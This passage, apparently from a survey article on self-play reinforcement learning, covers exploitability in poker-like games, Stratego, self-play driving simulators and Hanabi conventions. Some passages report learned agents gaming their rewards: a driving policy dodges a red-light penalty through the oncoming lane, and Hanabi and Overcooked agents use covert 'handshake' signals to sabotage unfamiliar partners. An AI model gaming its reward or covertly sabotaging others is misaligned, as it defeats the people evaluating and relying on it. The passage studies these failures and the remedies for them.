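Rudolph and colleagues used this software to compare seven learning algorithms on five games. One was a version of Liar's Dice. The other four were two versions each of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex, played on 3×3 boards with each player's moves hidden from the other. The two versions differ in whether a player who tries an occupied cell loses a turn.

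Three of the algorithms were ordinary policy-gradient methods, including the widely used PPO. They were compared with four others. One was a neural version of fictitious play, and another was PSRO, which trains each new agent against the equilibrium mixture of earlier ones. The third was based on counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard way to solve poker-like games. This method adds up how much better each action would have done at every information state, then shifts play towards the actions with the highest totals. The fourth was R-NaD, which DeepMind had used for Stratego.

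The team tried 50 settings for each algorithm in each game, with three runs per setting. They then ran the best five settings ten more times each, so that a lucky run during tuning couldn't decide the result. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and the whole study took more than 345,000 processor-hours.

The three policy-gradient methods did best, and about equally well. Neural fictitious play and R-NaD matched or approached them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO was rarely competitive, and the neural regret method never was. The table gives exploitability for two of the games, where a value of 1 means that the best attacker wins every time.

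| Method | Hidden tic-tac-toe | Hidden Hex, lost-turn version |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO, median of 50 settings | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| PSRO, better than 90% of settings | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Magnetic mirror descent (policy gradient) | about 0.14 | about 0.20 |
| Exact fictitious play, 512 rounds | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Exact regret minimisation (discounted version), 512 rounds | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |

The figures for magnetic mirror descent are approximate and come from a check of whether the team's code reproduced earlier results. If there were no draws, an exploitability of 0.20 would mean that the best attacker wins 60% of games. The policy-gradient agents were still exploitable, but much less so than most of the PSRO agents. The exact methods in the last two rows store a separate entry for every information state, which is impossible in a much larger game.

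PSRO did occasionally find an equilibrium in the version of hidden Hex where a player who hits an occupied cell can try again. In that game the first player has a fixed strategy that always wins, so it doesn't need to randomize its actions.

The tuning helps explain why many researchers had dismissed ordinary policy-gradient methods for such games. These methods often include an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over several actions. Average results were best with a bonus coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Earlier studies may have tested PPO with settings suited to tasks without an opponent, where being predictable does little harm.

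The study doesn't show that policy-gradient methods are always better. Four of the five games are similar, and the team tested only one version of each competing approach, although PSRO alone has dozens. Preliminary experiments suggested that all the methods would keep improving beyond 10 million steps. The team had also predicted the outcome, which could have biased the comparison, but they gave every algorithm the same number of settings and published all the runs.

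### How a penalty damps the cycling

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning...*, introduced magnetic mirror descent. At each step, it replaces the current policy πₜ with the policy π that maximises

average of q(a) − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, πₜ)

Here q(a) is the current value of action a, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The last term keeps each step small. The middle term penalises distance from a reference policy ρ, called the magnet, with strength α. If the magnet gives every action the same probability, the penalty works like an entropy bonus. Developers use a similar penalty to keep language models close to a reference model.

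Suppose, for example, that both players use this rule in rock-paper-scissors with η = 0.2 and no magnet. Near the equal mixture, their policies circle it and move about 0.7% farther away each round. With the magnet added at α = 0.2, they still circle it but get about 3% closer each round, which shrinks the distance by 96% over 100 rounds.

Sokota and colleagues proved that this exponential convergence holds in two-player zero-sum games generally, if the players know the exact value of each action and take small enough steps. But the penalty also changes the policies' end point to a "quantal response equilibrium", in which better actions get higher probability and no action's probability reaches zero.

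A Kuhn poker player who holds a king and faces a bet wins 2 chips by calling and loses 1 by folding. With a uniform magnet and α = 1, the player ends up folding this unbeatable hand about 5% of the time. With α = 0.2, that falls to about 3 times in 10 million. A fixed magnet therefore keeps exploitability above zero, as *NashDreamer* (2026) notes. A weaker penalty leads closer to the true equilibrium but takes longer, because the step size has to shrink too. Halving α takes about four times as many steps under the guarantee that Sokota and colleagues proved.

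Designers often start with a strong penalty and weaken it during training. According to *NashDreamer*, there is no known proof that magnetic mirror descent converges under such a schedule. The schedule can also fail when most actions are useless, as Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) showed in *EMAgnet*. They used a form of rock-paper-scissors in which the agent has to walk across a grid to choose its throw, and forfeits if it doesn't arrive in time. A uniform magnet kept pulling the agent towards useless movements. By the time the penalty was weak enough for the agent to stop forfeiting, it was too weak to make the agent mix its throws.

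Maidment and colleagues instead used a moving average of the agent's own network weights as the magnet. As the agent learned to avoid forfeiting, the magnet stopped pulling it towards forfeiting but still encouraged it to mix the throws it had recently used. This version converged within 2 million steps, while an agent with a uniform magnet and a steadily weakening penalty barely improved for about 7 million steps. The averaged network was often less exploitable than the agent's latest policy, much as the average is safer than the latest throw in fictitious play.

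The proof for magnetic mirror descent assumes more information than an agent gets from playing sample games. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first convergence proof for a policy-gradient method that learns from sample games. The method adds a penalty, makes the agent explore every information state, and changes early decisions more slowly than later ones. The proof guarantees that at least one policy during training comes close to an equilibrium of the penalised game, but not that the last one does. It also doesn't cover neural networks trained with PPO.

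According to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training time in such guarantees grows polynomially with the number of states. This is good in theory but offers little reassurance for a game with 10⁵³⁵ states.

### Games too large to check

Stratego has about that many states. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players identify enemy pieces mainly by fighting them. DeepMind (2022) trained its Stratego program, DeepNash, with R-NaD, which builds the penalty into the reward. After each stage of self-play, the latest policy becomes the new reference, and training stops when the reference no longer changes.

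*Stratego Master* reports that DeepNash won 97.1% of 800 games against other programs and 84% of its games against human experts, ranking third on the online platform Gravon. DeepNash also learned to bluff by moving weak pieces as if they were strong.

DeepMind said that DeepNash's play converges to an equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit. Its training method, R-NaD, was designed to achieve this, but the match results don't measure exploitability, because human opponents may not have found the best attack. In the five games where Rudolph and colleagues could calculate exploitability, R-NaD usually did worse than ordinary policy-gradient methods.

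*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a newer Stratego program that learns from scratch through self-play. Its training uses a strong penalty and large updates early in training, and a weaker penalty and smaller updates later. A second network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. During a game, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of those pieces from this network and searches for a better move than its trained policy would choose.

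Search can improve play against most opponents but also introduce new weaknesses. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) analyses methods that keep adjusting a policy during play. A penalty limits how far the policy can shift, but exploitability can still rise in the worst case. An adjustment that is safe in one part of the game can exceed the expected limit when the agent makes similar ones everywhere.

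*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) provides somewhat better evidence from human play. Its agent learned a real-time strategy game with hidden information through plain policy-gradient self-play, using four GPUs for seven days. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first player had 256 games to look for a reliable way to win, far more than AlphaStar's anonymous opponents had, and still won only 26% of them. But a person may miss a strategy that a trained attacker would find, as people did with KataGo for years.

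Success in smaller games doesn't show that a method will work in larger ones either. In a very small game, an agent meets the same information states repeatedly and can learn precise probabilities for each. In a large game, it never sees most states in training and has to generalise. An attacker could steer play towards states where the agent generalises badly. Training an attacker, as Timbers and colleagues do, can reveal such weaknesses but can't rule them out.

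### Starting from recorded positions

Training can cover more of a large game if some games start partway through, from positions that other players have reached. KataGo's developers did this with positions from cyclic attacks. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in games with hidden information.

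The test games were versions of Kuhn poker and the card game Goofspiel in which an agent has to cross a grid to carry out each action. Some agents started from positions recorded from players that could navigate the grid but chose their actions at random. In the hardest version of Goofspiel, these agents kept improving even though the recorded strategies were poor, while agents that always started from the beginning learned almost nothing.

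Hidden information creates a risk that doesn't arise in Go. Suppose a Kuhn poker agent practises holding a queen, with each hand starting just after a recorded opponent's bet, and those opponents bluffed with every jack. Half the bets in training are then bluffs, so the agent learns to always call. A different opponent could bet only with kings and win 2 chips from each queen instead of 1. Self-play can't correct the mistake if every practice hand starts after the opponent has decided to bet.

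Lanier and colleagues designed a game in which starting training from recorded positions would leave an agent exploitable. When every training game started this way, exploitability settled above 0.7, while ordinary self-play brought it close to zero. They largely fixed the problem by starting half the games normally and giving the agent a signal that showed which kind of start each game had. After training, they set the signal to "normal". They saw little sign of the problem in Kuhn poker or Goofspiel, so it may be uncommon, but few designers could check for it in a game too large to calculate exploitability exactly.

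### Taking actions away

Exploitability calculations assume that both sides' options stay the same. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) tested what happens when an adversary can remove some of an agent's legal actions, as an attacker might by disabling a robot's motor or a software tool. The adversary learned which action to remove in each situation while the agent and its opponent continued training through self-play.

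In the largest game, a poker variant with 40 cards, the agent lost an average of 0.09 chips per hand with all its actions available, 0.63 when actions were removed at random and 3.00 when the adversary chose which to remove. Kujur found large losses with several learning algorithms, including neural fictitious play. Further training didn't help. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting, a normally trained agent lost 0.58 per hand when actions were removed only during testing, and 2.65 after further training with actions missing. The opponent was also learning, and probably got better at exploiting the missing actions.

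These losses don't necessarily mean that the agents were badly trained by self-play. Kuhn poker has only two actions at each decision, so removing one leaves the agent no choice. With the adversary active at all six of the agent's information states, the agent lost 0.98 chips per hand, but no policy could have chosen differently. Kujur didn't compare the agents in the larger games with the best possible play under the same restrictions, so it is unclear how much of their losses better training could have prevented.

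The experiments show that low exploitability in one game doesn't guarantee low exploitability in another with fewer options. Training with randomly missing actions reduced the average loss in Leduc hold'em from 2.45 to 1.82, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Training with a fixed collection of random restrictions didn't help. Kujur suggests protecting the few decisions where losing an action does the most harm.

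### Keeping flawed opponents on purpose

Weak strategies can be useful in a training population. Murgoci and colleagues deliberately kept weak players, including the nit, as opponents for their poker agent AlphaExploitem. The agent also trained against a league of strong past versions of itself and a wider collection of older ones. It can read the record of earlier hands against the same opponent, so it can learn to recognise a weakness and adapt.

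The table shows average winnings per hand against the flawed training opponents. The last row averages the maximum possible winnings that Murgoci and colleagues calculated for each opponent.

| Player | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Agent trained only in the league | 0.03 | about 0.5 |
| AlphaExploitem, with earlier hands hidden | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| AlphaExploitem | 0.38 | 1.10 |
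| Best response to each opponent | 0.41 | 1.53 |

AlphaExploitem won almost as much as possible in Kuhn poker and more than twice as much as equilibrium play in Leduc hold'em. It lost most of its advantage when it couldn't see earlier hands. In Leduc hold'em, it did just as well against flawed players it hadn't trained against.

AlphaExploitem can train against a nit without having to play like one. Keeping the flawed opponent in the training population gives the agent a chance to learn how to exploit the flaw. The danger in the earlier cases was that the flaw remained in the agent people would use.

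Adapting to weak opponents may still create a new weakness. An opponent could pretend to be overcautious for many hands, wait for AlphaExploitem to start bluffing more, and then call its bluffs. Murgoci and colleagues tested one Kuhn poker player that switched between two fixed styles every 50 hands, but they did not train an attacker to manipulate AlphaExploitem. Coming close to breaking even against equilibrium play, as AlphaExploitem did, does not rule out such a weakness, because the overcautious "nit" does the same and still loses a quarter of a chip per hand to an opponent that targets it.

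## Driving policies trained only against copies of themselves

The best evidence that self-play can produce safe behaviour comes from simulated driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that trained only against copies of itself and then drove an average of 3 million km in simulation between incidents. Crashes reduce a driver's reward, so training directly discourages unsafe driving. But nobody appears to have trained an adversarial vehicle against the finished policy. Similar policies from other teams broke traffic rules that their reward left out, and collided more often among recorded human drivers than among copies of themselves.

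### One network, many kinds of driver

Researchers at Apple built a simulator called Gigaflow that runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors. Each world contains up to 150 road users, who start at random places on a map and try to reach random destinations. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days and cost roughly $8,000. It used no recordings of human drivers and no scripted traffic situations.

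A single neural network controls every road user. It observes the surrounding traffic, its own vehicle's size and handling, and the weights in its own reward. Reaching a destination earns 1 point. A collision subtracts 0.1 points for each metre per second of speed, plus an amount the simulator draws at random between 0 and 3 for each driver. A crash at 10 metres per second therefore subtracts 1 point from the most reckless driver and 4 from the most careful. The simulator also varies the penalties for running red lights, leaving the lane and braking harshly. Vehicles range from 0.8 to 7 metres long, so the same network learns to move like a pedestrian, a cyclist or a truck.

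Each driver has to cope with cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the traffic, and it cannot tell in advance which is which because it cannot see their reward weights. These drivers have different aims, whereas Czempin and Gleave's opponents in Laser Tag differed only in the random starting weights of their networks. The variety also adds little computation, because every driver's experience trains the same network.

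Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also added faults that no reward would produce. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked suddenly at random moments. Training discarded these drivers' experience, so the policy learned to deal with the faults without learning to copy them.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tested whether varied rewards produce varied drivers by training their own policies in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. 49% of collisions involved a driver whose collision penalty was in the lowest tenth of the range, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. The other driver's penalty made little difference, which suggests that a careful driver has limited ability to avoid a careless one.

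*SHRED* (2026) points out that the variety in Gigaflow's population comes mainly from different settings of one shared network. If that network misjudges some arrangement of traffic, every driver may make the same mistake, much as both players did when KataGo trained against itself.

### Why a crash is a losing move

Self-play has succeeded mostly in variants of zero-sum games, as *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes, whereas driving is probably a general-sum game with many players. Drivers compete for road space, but they all want to avoid a crash.

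Suppose two cars reach a junction together. If both go, they crash and each loses 3 points. If only one goes, it earns 1 and the car that waits earns 0.9. If both wait, each earns 0.5. Each car therefore does best by doing the opposite of the other. A driver who always goes will keep crashing into copies of itself, so training will make that habit rarer.

This fault is also easy to find during training. The cyclic attack on KataGo required a long series of unusual moves before the mistake had any consequence, but untrained driving policies crash constantly and are penalised immediately.

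However, the junction has two equilibria without a crash. In one, the car on the left always goes first, and in the other, the car on the right does. Self-play may settle on either, and both work perfectly among copies, but a driver who has learned one convention can crash into a driver who has learned the other. The argument also covers only harms that the reward penalises.

### Results on outside benchmarks

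Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three driving benchmarks without further training. CARLA uses routes of 1–3 km with hand-designed hazards. The other two, nuPlan and Waymax, use scenarios that start from recorded traffic and last 8 to 14 seconds. Scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow policy | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three route sets | 94.7 | 88.3 |
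| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

Waymax has no overall score, so the team combined its measures of progress, collisions and leaving the road into one. They also reviewed every collision in nuPlan and Waymax to decide who caused it.

| | nuPlan | Waymax |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 1,118 | 44,097 |
| Collisions | 15 | 187 |
| Caused by a faulty starting position or sensor noise | 9 | 78 |
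| Caused by other road users | 6 | 104 |
| Policy at fault and able to avoid it | 0 | 5 |

This is an impressive record, although the team that trained the policy also judged who was at fault. Under nuPlan's automatic scoring, the result was a little less favourable, at 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. On CARLA, the team attributed a third of all infractions to gridlock among the benchmark's own vehicles and another fifth to pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road.

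The nuPlan result is less informative than it looks. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) found that a simple program that follows its lane and checks for collisions can score well on that benchmark. In both nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars also set their speed by a fixed formula based on the gap ahead. Such traffic was new to the policy, but the test does not show how it would handle people's reactions.

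The figure of 3 million km comes from a separate test in Gigaflow itself. The policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, which included any collision, however slight, and any departure from the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of 829,000 km between police-reported crashes for American drivers, and one estimate of 24,800 km between crashes of any kind in San Francisco.

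Those comparisons favour the policy, because its test was much easier than real traffic. All 50 cars in each world used the same network with the same cautious settings. They made 15 decisions per second, rather than the three or so used in training, and treated their own vehicles as 10 cm larger on each side. The test therefore measures how well careful copies cooperate, not how safe the policy would be with real sensors or among the aggressive drivers that the same network can imitate.

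It is also unclear how much of the safety comes from self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a self-play policy with one that learned as the only trained car among recorded and rule-based traffic. The self-play policy did about as well but had no consistent advantage, even after twice as many training updates.

### Traffic rules without a penalty

Sisask and colleagues' policies show which unsafe habits can survive self-play. They were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's network and had much less driving experience. One of the two, a transformer, had an average score of only 23 on the three CARLA route sets, but it hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy did. Most of the difference in score came from other failures, including broken traffic rules.

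In some of these failures, the policy avoided the penalty for running a red light. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a line at the light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane without losing any reward. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team reviewed. Most of the rest arose because CARLA applies a stricter rule to cars already crossing when the light changes.

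The team did not penalise cars for failing to stop at stop signs, because most stop lines in Tartu only require drivers to give way. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they reviewed, the policy had no other vehicle to deal with. In 14%, its failure to stop created a dangerous situation.

The researchers then staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of encounters, contrary to the legal rule. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority, so they might be dangerous to a driver who relies on the priority rule.

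The policy did worse with pedestrians, stopping for only 39% of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove in front of them 15% of the time. These pedestrians followed fixed paths and had no reward of their own, so no player lost any reward when a car made them wait.

Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights or stop signs on CARLA, even though Sisask and colleagues believe its red-light penalty was very similar to theirs. More training or a larger network may therefore help. They also propose more direct remedies, such as penalising cars for driving through a junction on red in any lane or passing pedestrians who are waiting to cross.

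### Failures that more self-play repeats

A driving policy that rarely crashes can still fail by giving way too often. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied a self-play policy after 100 billion steps of training. The policy had mastered common situations, and most of its remaining failures were timeouts, in which it kept giving way or sat in a deadlock. Further self-play mostly repeated these failures, because the policy kept waiting and never tried going, which would have worked.

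The same network could already drive more assertively under different reward settings, and Wei and colleagues used this to address its failures. They returned to a moment before each failure and let the car try again with settings that ranged from cautious to aggressive. They kept a retry only if the car completed its task and no other vehicle crashed or left the road as a result. If a second run also succeeded, they trained the policy to act that way under its normal settings.

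This took 1 billion additional steps, including the failed retries. It improved the policy's scores in all eight kinds of traffic the team tested. Choosing a more aggressive style for the whole journey did not achieve the same balance between completing tasks and avoiding crashes.

### Cars trained to cause crashes

Nothing in Gigaflow's training rewarded a driver for causing a crash. Even the most reckless drivers lost points for a collision, though only a few. The policy therefore practised with careless drivers but never with malicious ones. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not report training an adversary against it, as Gleave and colleagues did against the simulated fighters.

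Such a test needs restrictions, because any car can ram another and a crash reveals a fault only if the victim could have avoided it. In *ARC* (Adversarially Robust Control), Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) ran a similar test on a policy trained without self-play. It had learned to follow the car ahead on a highway by imitating a simulator's built-in driver. An adversary controlled the car in front and earned more reward as the gap between the two cars shrank. Limits on the adversary's speed and braking kept every collision preventable.

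The original follower never crashed in ordinary highway tests, but a new adversary caused an average of 800 collisions in 2,500 episodes. Kuutti and colleagues then retrained the follower against different numbers of adversaries, most of which kept learning as the follower improved. They also penalised the follower for straying too far from its original behaviour. The table shows how each version did against new adversaries.

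| Follower's training | Collisions in 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 800 |
| One fixed adversary | 2,490 |
| One learning adversary | 1,150 |
| 5 learning adversaries | 456 |
| 10 learning adversaries | 224 |
| 25 learning adversaries | 78 |
| 50 learning adversaries | 320 |

Training against a single adversary made the follower more vulnerable to other adversaries. Training against 25 cut collisions by about 90% and didn't affect ordinary driving. Using 50 worked less well than using 25, probably because total training was fixed and each adversary got too little of it. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected the same problem in their experiments with walking robots.

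The penalty for straying from the original behaviour also mattered. Without it, a follower trained against one fixed adversary had no collisions, but it stayed an average of 585 metres behind the car in front. That made it useless as a driver, yet a test that counted only crashes would have ranked it first.

These results show that a driving program can have a weakness that normal driving doesn't reveal. Gigaflow's policy trained with far more varied traffic, so we can't conclude from them that it has a similar weakness. Newer methods also train the surrounding traffic to expose a driving program's failures, and Wei and colleagues name two, ADV-0 and AWM.

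Researchers have measured exploitability more directly in racing. *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) trained agents for racing and other zero-sum games with a form of fictitious play, and reported low exploitability. But exact best responses are rarely practical to compute in games with continuous movement, so this is weaker evidence than the exact exploitability figures for small poker games.

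### Driving among people

Self-play drivers never see human conventions, so they may fail with people as other agents fail with unfamiliar partners. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found their policy surprisingly human-like. It scored 0.62 on a benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic, while the human recordings themselves scored 0.72. But road users that never moved scored 0.50.

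Distelzweig and colleagues tested a self-play policy with a simple, fixed reward in 1,000 difficult situations taken from real traffic. They scored each drive out of 100 for quality, but gave it zero if the policy caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its goal.

| Driver | Among self-play cars | Among replayed human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59 | 37 |
| Rule-based program | 29 | 21 |
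| Model trained to imitate people | 34 | 38 |
| Rule-based program with self-play as a fallback | 74 | 52 |

The researchers concluded that self-play policies overfit to the opponents they train with. Overfitting is probably part of the explanation, but the rule-based program, which had not trained with anyone, also did worse among the human recordings. Self-play traffic may be easier to drive in. The policy also lacked Gigaflow's varied rewards, which might have prepared it better.

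A small amount of human data can reduce the problem. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to imitate recorded drivers. They then ran self-play with a penalty for departing from that network's choices, much like the "magnet" used in poker-like games. The only other rewards were +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

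| Human driving data | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions among replayed human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Adding human data also made the crashes less severe. The share of at-fault collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which the risk of serious injury rises sharply, fell from 23% to 2%. The pure self-play policy drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps, finishing its short trips in an average of 3.8 seconds, compared with 6.4 for the version with human data. Its reward was higher for arriving sooner and included no penalty for frightening other drivers.

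Replayed drivers are an imperfect substitute for people because they follow their recorded paths whatever the policy does. A real driver might brake to prevent a crash or react in a way that causes one. In the 200 hardest situations, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% even with human data, though some were almost impossible to avoid because a recorded car cut in abruptly.

Training directly against the recordings also had a drawback. Cornelisse and colleagues found that policies trained this way caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of drives among recorded human drivers, but in 0.8–1.2% of drives among their own copies. The policies had learned to drive around cars that never respond, and were less reliable when other cars reacted to them.

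## Partners that learn private conventions or collusion: Hanabi and pricing

Self-play trains simulated drivers not to crash, but it doesn't correct behaviour that benefits both players. For example, two partners in a card game can develop a code that no other player understands, and two sellers can both charge customers more than they would under competition.

Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, can reveal that a behaviour depends on a particular partner. In the card game Hanabi, agents that score almost perfectly with their training partners often fail with unfamiliar ones. Pricing algorithms that keep prices high together also tend to lose that ability with unfamiliar partners, but this helps customers.

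### Private codes in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. The deck has five colours and ranks from 1 to 5. The team builds one stack per colour in order of rank and scores a point for each card, so a perfect score is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint, which points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Each hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, and discarding a card regains one. The team also has three lives and loses one whenever someone plays a card out of order.

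Because hints are scarce, a team does better when each one conveys more than it literally states. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) describes how self-play creates extra meanings by accident. Suppose an agent happens to give a red hint more often when its partner's second card is playable. The partner learns to play that card after a red hint, the team scores, and training strengthens both habits. Eventually a red hint means "play your second card". Another pair may develop a different code from different accidents.

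Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how badly such codes fail with unfamiliar partners. They trained twelve agents by self-play, using four network designs with three random starting points each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 when paired with one another. One agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint to mean that it should play its second card. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) reports that Nolan Bard and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap, with agents scoring 20 to 22 points in self-play and 0 to 5 in cross-play.

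### Training across a game's symmetries

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive its payoff, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents settle on one of the 1-point levers, since that earns the most with a training partner. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers from one another, so two separately trained agents match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do much better if both chose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

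The method, Other-Play, leads agents to this choice by shuffling the interchangeable parts of a game during training. If J(π₁, π₂) is the average score when two policies play together, self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. An agent that picks one of them now matches its partner only one time in nine even during training, so it learns to prefer the 0.9 lever.

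The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. In every training game, each agent sees its own random relabelling, so a card that looks red to one may look blue to the other. A hint still identifies the same cards for both, but the agents can no longer give red a secret meaning.

The table shows average scores with and without Other-Play. Hu and colleagues also tested an extra training task in which agents predict whether each of their own cards is playable.

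| Training | With training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play greatly improved cooperation with new partners while barely reducing cooperation with training partners. But a private code can still persist if it treats all colours alike. For example, one Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. The simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with partners from other training runs, while more complex networks developed a wider range of strategies and cooperated less well.

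Other-Play also requires designers to identify the symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes agents that discover useful relabellings for themselves and coordinate well in cross-play.

Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents together in Hanabi but did not get high cross-play scores. They note that this approach would fail in the lever game too, because a whole population can agree on one of the 1-point levers and still be unable to coordinate with outsiders.

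People also scored higher with the Other-Play agent. Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with it and one with a leading self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points, so good results in that kind of cross-play don't guarantee good results with people.

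Agents from different random starts may still be a fair substitute for agents programmed by separate teams. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained Other-Play agents for another cooperative game, Yokai, using eleven versions of the software that differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This result covers only one game and one method, and the team had already discarded eleven other versions that did poorly in self-play.

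### Agents that learn to sabotage strangers

Designers can also prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners by training it with a varied population, but the partners' conventions must really differ. One approach rewards each new agent for scoring well with copies of itself and badly with agents already in the population. It maximises J(new, new) − α × J(new, old), where J is a pair's score and α sets how much incompatibility counts.

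An agent can exploit this reward by recognising partners that aren't its copies and losing to them on purpose. Suppose α is 1, and a new agent scores 24 with its copies and 2 with an old agent because their conventions differ. Its reward is 22. If it instead used the old agent's conventions with its copies but deliberately scored 0 with the old agent, its reward would be 24, so training favours sabotage over learning different conventions.

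Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, use the term "handshake" for a signal that lets an agent identify a stranger. In their example from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver meals, one cook puts a plate in an odd place. A partner from the same training run picks it up, and the two cook normally. If the partner leaves the plate there, the first cook sabotages the game. The handshake barely lowers self-play scores, so those scores would not reveal the sabotage.

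Cui and colleagues measured sabotage in Hanabi. They took four existing agents and trained new ones to be incompatible with each, using either a simple method or their own, called ADVERSITY. In the simple method, a quarter of training games paired the new agent with the existing one and reversed the score. To compare the methods, they counted how often each new agent played a card that hints had already shown to be unplayable.

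| Existing agent | Sabotages per game, simple method | Sabotages per game, ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot, which favours rank hints | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot, which favours colour hints | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot, which imitates people | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| OBL, which avoids arbitrary codes | 2.04 | 0.09 |

The simple method's agents also averaged 1.57 sabotages per game with existing agents they had not trained against, so they had learned to sabotage strangers in general. The ADVERSITY figures are close to the 0.06 per game that ordinary OBL agents commit through mistakes and risky bets when playing with copies of themselves.

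ADVERSITY prevents sabotage by hiding whom the agent is playing with. For each move in a practice game, it goes through these steps:

1. The agent chooses a move, having seen the game so far.
2. The method decides at random whether the partner is a copy of the agent or the existing agent.
3. It draws a plausible set of hidden cards. If the partner is the existing agent, it assumes that the existing agent made all the earlier moves. Otherwise it assumes that an earlier version of the new agent made them.
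4. It plays out the move and the partner's reply with those cards. Points count in the agent's favour with a copy and against it with the existing agent.

The agent sees the same history in both cases, so it cannot tell whether it should try to win or lose. It does best with moves that its copies will understand and the existing agent will misread. For example, the agent trained against Rank Bot learned to use colour hints to point out playable cards. It averaged 19.8 points with Color Bot, while the equivalent agent trained with the simple method averaged 1.1. But the method requires a lot of computation and works only in turn-based games where players can see every action.

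### Sabotage in games without hidden information

Players in Overcooked can see the whole kitchen, so there are no hidden cards to redraw. Sarkar and colleagues instead add "mixed-play" to the training. Each mixed-play game begins with a random mixture of moves from copies and strangers. At an unannounced moment, the agent starts playing only with its copy and earns points in the normal way from then on, so sabotaging the game before the switch lowers its own reward.

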